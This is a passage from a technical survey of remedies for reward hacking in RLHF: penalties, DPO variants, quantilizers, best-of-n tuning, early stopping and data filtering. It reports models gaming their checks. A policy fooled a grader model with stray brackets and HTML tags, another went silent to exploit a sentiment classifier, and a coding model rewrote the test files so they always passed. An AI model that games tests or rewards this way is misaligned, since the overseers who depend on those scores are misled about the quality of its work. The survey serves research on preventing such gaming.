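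If we replace the KL penalty with (β/2) · χ², setting the derivative to zero shows that the best policy multiplies each reference probability by (r(y) − c)/β, or by zero if r(y) is below c. The constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. The multiplier grows linearly with the reward, rather than exponentially as it does under the KL penalty.

| β | Share of D, KL | True reward, KL | Share of D, χ² | True reward, χ² |
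|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.33 | 0.3% | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 1.44 | 0.5% | 1.44 |
| 0.2 | 48.0% | 0.41 | 0.9% | 1.72 |
| 0.01 | 100% | −1.00 | 11.3% | 1.33 |

The same β has different effects under the two penalties, so the fairest comparison is between their best results, 1.46 for KL and 1.73 for χ². The χ² penalty is also safe over a much wider range of β, which matters because a team usually has to choose β without seeing the true reward. But it still only determines where optimization stops, and at β = 0.001 the policy always gives D. Neither penalty would help if the reference policy gave D as often as B.

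### When a correlated proxy breaks down

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a new definition of reward hacking and use χ² divergence to derive a guarantee from it. They observe that people choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in ordinary behavior. They therefore require a proxy to have a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. In RLHF, the base policy is the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

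The mean score in the four-reply example counts as a proxy, with a correlation of 0.83. Under the KL penalty, reward hacking in this sense begins when β drops below about 0.27 and the true reward falls below 1.19. This definition is more lenient than that of overoptimization, which starts earlier, when the true reward peaks at 1.46.

Their bound applies to any policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does. Measure each reward's gain over the base policy in standard deviations under that policy. Then

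true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)].

One way to derive the bound is to write the standardized proxy as ρ times the standardized true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder e, which has mean zero and variance one under the base policy. By Cauchy–Schwarz, another policy can raise the average of e by at most √χ², and rearranging gives the bound. For a policy that always gives B, the proxy gain is 1.69 standard deviations and the deduction is 0.98, which guarantees a true gain of 0.33 points; the actual gain is 0.61. For a policy that always gives D, the proxy gain is 4.46 and the deduction is 17.8, so the bound doesn't guarantee any true gain.

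This guarantee covers errors that all the reward models share, because it doesn't depend on disagreement between them. It requires an estimate of ρ, which takes true judgments of the base policy's behavior. A positive bound proves that the policy has improved, but Laidlaw and colleagues show that it is hard to guarantee in general that any policy will achieve one.

In the bound, χ² compares the states and actions that the two policies reach, while the KL penalty in RLHF compares only the actions they choose in each state. When a task has many steps, a small change in actions can lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes care, for example, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can provide a general lower bound on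 true reward.

They tested this in five environments. Penalizing visited states requires an extra network that learns to tell the two policies' behavior apart, because the divergence can't be calculated directly. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Gridworld |
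|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

Penalizing visited states made a large difference in the glucose task, where penalties on actions did no better than the base policy. Replacing KL with χ² usually mattered less. In RLHF, χ² led by 0.13, but the KL runs varied by 0.27 from seed to seed. State and action penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, because the whole reply counts as one action. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

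### Training directly on comparisons

Direct preference optimization (DPO) comes from the same formula for the best KL-penalized policy. Solved for the reward, the formula gives β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a term that is the same for every reply to a prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss, leaving

−log σ(β log(π(y_chosen)/π_ref(y_chosen)) − β log(π(y_rejected)/π_ref(y_rejected))).

The policy thus contains its own implied reward. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO can overoptimize even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR summaries with DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use the same difference of logarithms in other loss functions. For each they tried seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to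 compare the results with the dataset's summaries.

Under all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, quality often peaked after a quarter of a single pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, although a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well. Larger models were more robust, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Neither the training loss nor the implied reward's accuracy on comparisons reliably predicted which checkpoint wrote the best summaries.

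Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to replies that don't appear in the loss. Suppose the data contain two comparisons, one in which y₁ beats y₂ and one in which y₂ beats y₁, and no comparison includes y₃. If the reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ equally often, the loss is lowest when the new policy does too. The loss is therefore the same for a policy that splits its replies evenly between y₁ and y₂ as for one that gives y₃ almost every time and splits the rest evenly between them.

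Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a χ² penalty to DPO's KL penalty. Their method, χPO, changes one line of code, replacing DPO's log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio π/π_ref. The added z corresponds to the χ² penalty. χPO keeps the logarithm because a χ² penalty alone can set a reply's probability to exactly zero, which breaks the link between policy and reward. If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy under the combined penalty makes no reply more than about 1 + R/β times as likely as it is under the reference model, compared with up to exp(R/β) times under KL alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, those limits are 11 and about 22,000.

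The theorem for χPO compares its policy with any other policy π. With a suitable β, and with probability at least 1 − δ, its true reward falls short of π's by at most a constant times

V · e²ᴿ · √(C · log(|Π|/δ) / n),

where n is the number of comparisons, |Π| the number of candidate policies and V a limit on differences in implied reward. C equals 1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref) and measures how well the data cover π. It is 4 for a policy that always gives B and 1,000 for one that always gives D. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy in the whole class, even when the policy we want to match is well covered.

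The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the replies people compare come from the reference policy, that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the candidate policies include the exact optimum. The bound is also very loose. With R = 3, V = 6, C = 4, 100,000 comparisons and log(|Π|/δ) = 100, the expression is about 150, while the true gap can't exceed 3. The theorem also doesn't protect a team that sets β too low, because part of the error grows in proportion to 1/β.

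An example from Huang and colleagues shows that a KL penalty can fail at every value of β. Half of the reference policy's replies are a safe answer worth 0.5, and most of the rest are worthless. Two rare replies are worth 1 and 0, but the data often contain neither, so the fitted reward may rank them the wrong way round. DPO gives the overrated rare reply too often if β is low and keeps too many of the ordinary worthless replies if β is high. The method with χ² can use a β low enough to favor the safe answer and still keep the overrated reply rare.

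The table shows the two methods' win rates on TL;DR after one, two and four passes through the data. The model had 1 billion parameters, and GPT-4o was the judge.

| β | Passes | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The methods performed equally well at the usual settings of β = 0.05 and one pass, but χPO degraded much less at poor settings. At β = 0.05, its win rate still fell 8 points between two and four passes, so it only slowed overoptimization there. At β = 0.005, its win rate stayed level over the range tested.

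### Worst-case policies

Many teams train on replies written by other models, which violates χPO's assumption that the replies come from the reference policy. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, avoid this assumption with an ensemble version of DPO called PEPO. It splits the comparisons into L parts and trains one policy on each, using adapters. Every policy has an implied reward, and PEPO takes the lowest of them for each reply, as WCO does with reward models. Putting that reward into the formula for the best KL-penalized policy cancels π_ref and leaves

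π_out(y) ∝ the lowest of π₁(y), …, π_L(y),

after a correction that puts the implied rewards on a common scale. A reply is therefore common only if every member gives it fairly often. To sample from this distribution, PEPO can draw a reply from one member and accept it with a probability equal to the lowest corrected value divided by the probability under that member. A faster approximation combines the members token by token.

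PEPO's guarantee again depends on how well the data cover one good policy, but it applies only when the prompts and replies can all be listed. The bound grows with the number of possible replies, so it isn't useful for a language model. The guarantee also needs a large ensemble. Even with one prompt and four possible replies, a 95% guarantee takes 21 members, whereas the experiments worked best with two or three.

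Those experiments used models of 7 to 34 billion parameters and comparisons of replies from many different language models. DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few passes and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and leveled off once L was large enough. With a Llama model, PEPO's best checkpoint won 76.1% of comparisons and χPO's won 70.7%. With Mistral, the figures were 87.2% and 82.8%. DPO's checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not its best one. PEPO's drawback is that it produces a rule for combining several models rather than a single model that a team could train further.

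In *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) instead train one policy against the worst preferences that are plausible given the data. Their preference model takes two replies and predicts which one people would pick, without scoring either separately.

Simple pessimism can backfire here by leading the policy to give replies that the data don't cover. Suppose the data show that y₁ always beats y₂ and never include y₃. A pessimistic policy has to do well against any opponent, under any preferences consistent with the data. The opponent can choose y₃, and in the worst case y₃ beats y₁, so the safest policy gives y₃ half the time. Gupta and colleagues fix this by limiting the opponent to replies that the data cover well, after which the safest policy always gives y₁.

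People would provably prefer the resulting policy to any well-covered one with a probability of at least ½ − 2√(Cε), where C measures coverage and ε is how much the plausible preference models disagree on the data. The guarantee is weak unless ε is tiny. With C = 4 and ε = 0.01, the lower bound is only 10%.

The practical algorithm, P3O, follows the theory only loosely. It trains the policy and the preference model against each other, with a penalty that keeps the preference model close to its original fit. The opponent policy is a running average of past policies, and the language model experiments omit the limit on the opponent's replies. A variant called PRPO does the same with an ordinary reward model.

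Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the results on summarization and on helpfulness dialogues. Over 20,000 training steps, the quality of DPO's outputs fell, while the quality of P3O's and PRPO's rose and stayed high. On summarization, P3O's best checkpoint beat DPO's in 65% of comparisons and beat the best checkpoint of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, in 63%. On helpfulness, P3O lost 67% of comparisons to Nash-EMA, which uses a preference model without pessimism. But Nash-EMA's replies were 40 to 50% longer, and P3O did much better when brevity also counted in the judging.

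On summarization, REINFORCE stayed closer to the reference policy than P3O and PRPO did, but it learned to write overlong summaries. P3O and PRPO kept their summaries about as long as the ones people had preferred. This is evidence against treating KL divergence as a measure of reward hacking, since a policy can exploit the reward while staying close to the reference policy, and it can also improve while moving far from it.

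### Avoiding sharp peaks

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the KL penalty with gradient regularization, which needs no reference policy. They argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks, where a small change to a reply causes a big jump in its score. If true quality changes gradually between similar replies, such a jump must be an error, so training should prefer broad, flat peaks.

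The method subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient from the objective. It approximates the effect of this penalty using the difference between two gradients, one at the current parameters and one after a small step along the first gradient. In one setup, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the replies took 7.4 seconds.

The table compares the method against a KL penalty on Qwen 2.5 models. The AlpacaFarm rows show win rates against reference replies. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the training preferences and judged the results. The GSM8K rows show accuracy on math problems, where either a fixed rule or a small language model was the grader during training.

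| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, rule, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, rule, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, model as grader, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, model as grader, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

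The biggest gains came when a model did the grading, even though it could see the correct answers. Without a penalty, the policy learned to fool the grader by adding extra brackets and HTML tags, and the gradient norm rose as accuracy collapsed. When the fixed rule did the grading, the KL penalty did more harm than good, which helps explain why many teams drop it in such training. The AlpacaFarm runs stopped early, so those results compare how good the policies got but don't show whether they would later decline.

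Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, which keep the KL penalty but regularly replace the reference policy with the current one. On TL;DR, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%, but left a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at about 82%. The formula for the best policy can't explain the gain, because if training reaches the optimum each time, five rounds at β = 1 lead to the same policy as one round at β = 0.2, which has a true reward of only 0.41 in the four-reply example. In the experiments, lowering β without resets also did not match the results with resets. Ackermann and colleagues think resets work by steering training toward flatter peaks, and they found that the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate late in each round.

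The theory assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. It also covers only errors that form sharp peaks. If a reward model overrates D and every paraphrase of D by the same amount, the peak is flat, and gradient regularization could steer the policy toward it. The gradient would stay small there, so its size would not reveal the error.

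## The policy as the place for caution: quantilizers and stopping short of the maximum

A penalty for leaving the reference policy discourages unusual replies, but a high enough proxy reward can outweigh it. Two other ways to restrain the policy are to give it a rule that never maximizes the proxy reward, or to stop optimizing before the true reward falls.

### Sampling from the top fraction

The best-known rule of this kind is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her paper. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution γ, such as the reference policy, ranks its outputs by proxy reward, and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it samples from the best-scoring tenth of what γ would produce.

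Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, gives the formal version. Outputs above the cutoff get probability γ(y)/q, those below it get zero, and an output that straddles the cutoff gets whatever makes the total one. No output's probability therefore exceeds γ(y)/q. If c(y) ≥ 0 is the harm that output y does, then

expected harm = Σ Q(y) c(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(y) c(y),

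where Q is the quantilizer's distribution. Expected harm is at most 1/q times the trusted distribution's own. The proof never uses the proxy reward, so the bound holds however wrong the proxy is.

Here is the rule applied to the four example replies, ranked by mean score (D, C, B, A).

| q | A (plain) | B (better) | C (fools three) | D (fools all five) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
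| 1 | 74.5% | 25.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 15.0% | 83.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.63 |
| 0.255 | 0% | 98.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 1.75 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 95.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 1.66 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 0.40 |

At q = 0.3 the chance of a bad reply is 1.7%, even though both bad replies outrank B. The best value of q gives 1.75, about the same as the best χ² penalty (1.73) and well above the best KL penalty (1.46). But q is one more setting that determines where optimization stops. Below about 0.023 the quantilizer does worse than the reference policy, and at 0.001 it always gives D.

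Carey turns the harm bound into a guarantee on true reward. Suppose the proxy never underrates an output, and let k be the amount by which it overrates the trusted distribution's outputs on average. Then

average true reward ≥ average proxy reward − k/q.

In the example, k is 0.041. At q = 0.3 the average proxy reward is 1.77, so the guarantee is 1.63, which is exactly what the quantilizer earns. At q = 0.01 the guarantee drops to −2.05. A team could estimate k by having people judge ordinary replies, but a sample of a hundred would probably include neither C nor D, which account for 40% of k here.

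Quantilizing also gets the most proxy reward possible under a given limit on how much more likely any output may become. *When to use quantilization* explains that the best policy under such a limit raises the top-ranked outputs to the limit until the probability runs out, which is what a quantilizer does. *Explained simply quantilizers* includes a comment calling this optimality result the important part of Taylor's work. Quantilizing suits cases where a team can name a safe policy but knows nothing about the harm except that it is never negative.

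A quantilizer can do much worse than the trusted distribution when hidden effects include both benefits and harms. Suppose half of the trusted outputs have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half a hidden harm of 10, so the average is zero. If the proxy scores the harmful half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 averages −10. Carey proves that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation of the trusted distribution has any guarantee.

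### Best-of-n as a rough quantilizer

A similar bound holds for best-of-n. It can return a reply only if that reply is among the n draws, and the chance of this is at most n times the reply's reference probability, so n takes the place of 1/q in the bound. In the example, best-of-10 returns C or D 4.9% of the time, just under the limit of 5%.

Best-of-10 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can each raise a reply's probability by at most a factor of 10. If no two replies tie, best-of-10 returns a reply at the 91st percentile of proxy reward on average, and the quantilizer returns one at the 95th. The quantilizer also has a higher KL divergence, 2.3 nats against 1.4. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n comes close to the highest proxy reward possible at a given KL divergence. Best-of-n is therefore nearly the best choice for a team that wants to limit KL divergence, while the quantilizer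 is best for limiting the largest increase in any single reply's probability.

Best-of-n is also easier to run than a quantilizer built by rejection sampling, which must first estimate the cutoff score and then draw about 1/q replies for each one it accepts. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes this as a lot of computation for the advantage it brings.

Training a network to behave like a quantilizer would avoid the repeated sampling, but how to do this is an open problem, according to one of the authors in a discussion of risk-averse AI on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization. The obvious method, training on only the top-scoring fraction of trusted outputs, produces a network that approximates the quantilizer's distribution, but the bound applies only to the exact distribution.

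Experiments with quantilizers are scarce, and the best-known ones, Carey's, don't involve language models. Carey trained quantilizers to imitate the top-scoring fraction q of human demonstrations in three tasks where the proxy reward was deliberately wrong. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the proxy was how far the body leaned forward, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the reinforcement learning agent in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was clearly better in Hopper, but quantilizers were somewhat worse in Mountain Car and Video Pinball.

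Video Pinball was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee, so the result is disappointing. A lack of data may partly explain it, because 1% of the 380 recorded games is about four.

### What the bound leaves open

The bound weakens quickly when a system quantilizes many small choices in a row. A rule that picks from the top half at every token could make a 300-token reply up to 2³⁰⁰ times more likely. Quantilizing whole replies brings the bound back to a factor of 1/q. An agent would similarly need to quantilize whole tasks, which means sampling each task from start to finish many times.

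How much quantilizing can increase harm across separate tasks depends on how the harm builds up. If each task does its own damage, the total is still at most 1/q times the base level. If a disaster requires ten independent steps to go wrong, each with a 1% chance, the base risk is 10⁻²⁰, and quantilizing each step at q = 0.1 can raise it to 10⁻¹⁰. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

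The limit on bad outputs applies equally to good ones, so it also caps the gain. If the trusted distribution solves a problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 solves it at most once in 10,000. A team can train the model on the quantilizer's outputs and quantilize again, but the factors multiply, so two rounds at q = 0.1 allow a hundredfold increase in harm.

Satisficing, which means accepting any reply that is good enough, doesn't limit harm by itself. A rule that accepts any mean score above 1.5 could return D every time. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing when a model generates replies, by maximizing one objective while keeping others above a threshold, but leaves open whether this reduces overoptimization.

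### When the trusted distribution is a learned imitator

All of these bounds are relative to γ, so if ordinary outputs are harmful, a quantilizer's outputs may be up to 1/q times as harmful. For language models, the reference policy is also only a network's prediction of what people would write, and that prediction may be untrustworthy in situations where the people themselves are trustworthy.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this matters for the KL penalty. Training an imitator ensures that it gives a reasonable probability to whatever people do, but it may also give a reasonable probability to actions people never take. If it gives such an action a probability of 1%, a policy that matches the imitator, and so also takes the action 1% of the time, has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite one from the people.

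The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about how people behave, giving a hypothesis of length L bits a prior weight of 2⁻ᴸ. Suppose we alter one of these hypotheses by adding the clause "after event E, maximize the proxy reward instead", which takes Δ bits to write. If E has never happened, both hypotheses fit the data equally well, so the altered one keeps at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight. Once E happens, a policy that maximizes the proxy reward has a KL divergence of at most Δ bits from the imitator, no matter how long it continues. This bound is small when both the event and the behavior that follows it are simple to describe.

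More data barely helps, because it rules out only events that have already occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They looked for the same weakness in Mixtral, an open language model, by having a policy play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The reward was a sentiment classifier's rating of how positive the student's replies were, and the policy had a fixed KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation. The policy learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5. Once both sides had gone silent, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the KL budget.

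GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's conversations 88.7% of the time when the KL budget was 20 nats, and still did 84.7% of the time when it was 10 nats. Longer conversations with the same 20-nat budget had a larger share of empty replies. A small KL divergence per token can be misleading, because the total budget is what matters.

A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to let the policy always do something that the base model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. A quantilizer with q = 0.01, applied to whole conversations, could raise the frequency of such behavior to at most 0.45% of conversations. This limit is much tighter, but it still depends on how often the base model does something that people might never do.

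The experiment shows a policy finding a simple pattern unlike human behavior within a fairly small KL budget. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to being optimal, and Mixtral is far from an ideal reasoner.

The proposed remedy is to make the imitator pessimistic. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If two hypotheses give three actions probabilities of (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the imitator uses (0.6, 0.3, 0) and asks a person for help the remaining 10% of the time. As long as the true demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. So a policy within some KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the demonstrator.

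Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a real language model. An ensemble could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend using one when mistakes could be catastrophic, because it may leave out a hypothesis that matters.

### Finding the best n

If true reward rises and then falls as n grows, a team could try to find the peak and stop there. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this hedging. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a calibration set of replies with both proxy and true rewards. It converts each proxy reward to a percentile u between 0 and 1. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a reply at percentile u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the average true reward is the integral of r(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the peak is where its derivative is zero:

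∫ r(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

Solving this with standard root-finding gives n ≈ 9.7 for the four replies. Best-of-10 is indeed the best choice, with an average true reward of 1.62.

HedgeTune can also tune two variants of best-of-n. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, draw n replies and pick one with probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is its proxy reward. When λ is zero, the choice is random, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. The best λ is the value at which proxy and true reward stop being correlated among the returned replies. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of replies, one plus a Poisson variable, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. For evenly spread rewards, it comes within 0.007 nats of the best policy under a KL penalty, with no training.

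The method relies on a theorem that the true reward either moves in one direction as optimization increases or changes direction exactly once. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. If the true reward is 1 between the 50th and 99th percentiles of proxy reward and again above the 99.99th, and 0 everywhere else, best-of-n averages 0.49 at n = 1, 0.90 at n = 10, 0.10 at n = 1,000 and 1.00 at n = 100,000. A single peak is guaranteed if the true reward rises and then falls as the proxy percentile increases. That is plausible for averages over many prompts, but the riddle about the sponge in Gao and colleagues' experiments shows that the condition can fail on single prompts.

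In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 replies to a single prompt and made the true reward fall as the proxy rose only among the top-scoring replies. Even when this affected just the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around n = 50 onward. They also trained 44-million-parameter proxies on a gold model's preferences, as Coste and colleagues had done, and tuning λ again avoided the decline. For proxies that conflicted with the gold reward from the start, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the proxy.

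Hedging prevents the decline if it is calibrated correctly, but a team has to collect true rewards to calibrate it. Calibration also produces one setting for all prompts, although the point where the decline begins under best-of-n varies by prompt.

### Drawing more samples without optimizing harder

A larger n makes the sample more likely to contain an excellent reply, but it also selects harder for errors. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) separates these two effects.

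They first show what best-of-n can guarantee. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error over the reference policy's replies. Since best-of-n makes no reply more than n times likelier, its average squared error is at most nε², and its average error at most √n·ε. For the four replies this gives 0.74 at n = 10, where the actual average error is 0.25. Ignoring constants, the true reward falls short of that of a comparison policy by at most

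R · C · log(R/ε) / n + √n · ε,

where R is the range of the reward and C is the coverage coefficient from the analysis of χPO, one plus the χ² divergence. The first term shrinks as n grows and the second increases. Huang and colleagues prove that the growth is real for some problems, and that even with the best n the shortfall can be as large as ε^(2/3). The ideal is proportional to ε. With ε = 0.001, that is the difference between 0.01 and 0.001.

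Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the policy that is optimal under a χ² penalty, without any training. That policy's multiplier from the earlier formula, written w(y) here, is the larger of (r(y) − c)/β and zero. The algorithm works as follows.

1. Draw n replies from the reference policy and score them.
2. Choose c so that the average of w over the sample is 1.
3. Go through the replies in turn, accepting each with a probability equal to w(y) divided by the largest value w can take.
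4. Return the first reply accepted, or one extra draw if none is.

Drawing more replies now only makes the output follow the target distribution more closely. With β = 0.2, the target for the four replies has an average true reward of 1.72, and the algorithm's average approaches that figure as n increases. The best-of-n average had fallen to −0.98 by n = 1,000. The same method would be impractical for a KL penalty, because the number of draws would grow like exp(R/β) instead of R/β. If R/β is 20, the KL penalty would need hundreds of millions of draws instead of a few dozen.

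The theorem bounds the shortfall, again ignoring constants, by

√C · ε + β · C + ε²/β.

With the right β, this guarantee matches the best any algorithm can achieve. It holds for every sufficiently large n, so the algorithm prevents unlimited decline if ε is small. Quality can still fall, since, as Huang and colleagues note, results may start above the guaranteed level and fall toward it.

The table shows the percentage gain in accuracy over a single reply from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, when each method could use up to 8,192 draws.

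| Task and method | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma (2B) | Llama (3B) | ArmoRM (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pessimism | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| GSM8K, best-of-n | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| MMLU, pessimism | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MMLU, best-of-n | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MATH, pessimism | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |
| MATH, best-of-n | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |

The clearest gain from pessimism was on GSM8K with OASST, the smallest reward model, where best-of-n did worse than no selection. The gain on MMLU with Gemma was slightly larger but far less certain, and many of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favors pessimism, because pessimism used its best β while best-of-n was fixed at n = 8,192. Huang and colleagues suspect that tasks with only right and wrong answers suit best-of-n unusually well, since their theory predicts little gap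 between the two methods on such tasks.

Yu and colleagues lowered the scores of unfamiliar replies instead of limiting the sampling. The two methods could be combined, because neither depends on how the other works.

### Stopping a training run early

The number of training steps plays a role like that of n, and the simplest remedy is to stop early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for when to stop. It represents a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. Each reward function is then a direction in that space, and the policy's total reward is its projection onto that direction. If the true reward is known to point within an angle θ of the proxy, any training step that makes an angle of less than 90° − θ with the proxy must raise the true reward too. Training stops when no such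 step is left.

This rule prevented the decline in every case they tested, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the attainable reward. Much of that loss was probably unnecessary, since the true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3% of their experiments on gridworlds and other small environments. For a language model, nobody can list the states, and θ is unknown.

Practical stopping rules rely on a warning sign instead. Miao and colleagues trained Llama2-7B with an ordinary reward model and used their outlier measure, the share of replies with unusual internal codes, to decide when to stop. GPT-4 judged the result better than that of a full run with a KL penalty. Their explanation is that the KL penalty restricts the policy throughout training, whereas early stopping leaves it free until the warning appears.

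A more direct sign is a falling score on a separate evaluation. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes ending a run after two consecutive falls and keeping the best checkpoint. In a simulator of a shared computing cluster, where 60% of the RLHF runs overoptimized and the rest kept improving, this rule caught 99% of the bad runs and stopped 1.5% of the good ones. Stopping at a fixed point also ended 64.5% of the good runs, and waiting for the training loss to level off caught only 38% of the bad ones.

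Those figures depend on the simulator's curves, in which quality peaks once and then declines steadily. No language model was trained. The rule also needs frequent evaluations. Checking every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computation, while checking every 30% saved less than 1%. The evaluation also has to be independent of the reward model, because a score that shares the reward model's errors will keep rising with the reward.

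## The data as the place for caution

KL penalties, quantilizers and early stopping limit how far a policy can exploit a faulty reward, but they don't correct the reward itself, as better data can. Caution about data can mean leaving out examples that teach hacking, choosing which behavior the data cover, or collecting new labels where the reward model is likely to be wrong. Collecting labels can conflict with pessimism, because a policy that avoids uncertain replies doesn't produce them for labeling.

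### Leaving out examples of hacking

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that makes reward hacking easy to measure. The model gets a few numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. It can edit two Python files, one for the answer and one that tests it. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file reports success. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem. A model can therefore earn the proxy reward by rewriting the test so that it always passes.

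Khalifa and colleagues first trained the models to imitate 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, a common practice that also keeps successful cheats. About 1.2% of the solutions were cheats. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on the proxy reward. When eight models skipped the imitation stage, only two learned to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat without that stage, but with it the model ended up cheating on 96% of problems. On HumanEval, a separate coding test, the share of its passing solutions that exploited the visible tests rose from 3% to 38%.

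Removing the cheating examples from the data before imitation learning kept hacking near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning. The remedies applied during reinforcement learning also brought hacking below 20%, but their effects on the true reward differed.

| Remedy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Strict instruction not to edit the tests | Fell to zero |
| Milder instruction | Settled near 0.4 |
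| Instruction to cheat in training, removed afterwards | Fell early, then partly recovered |
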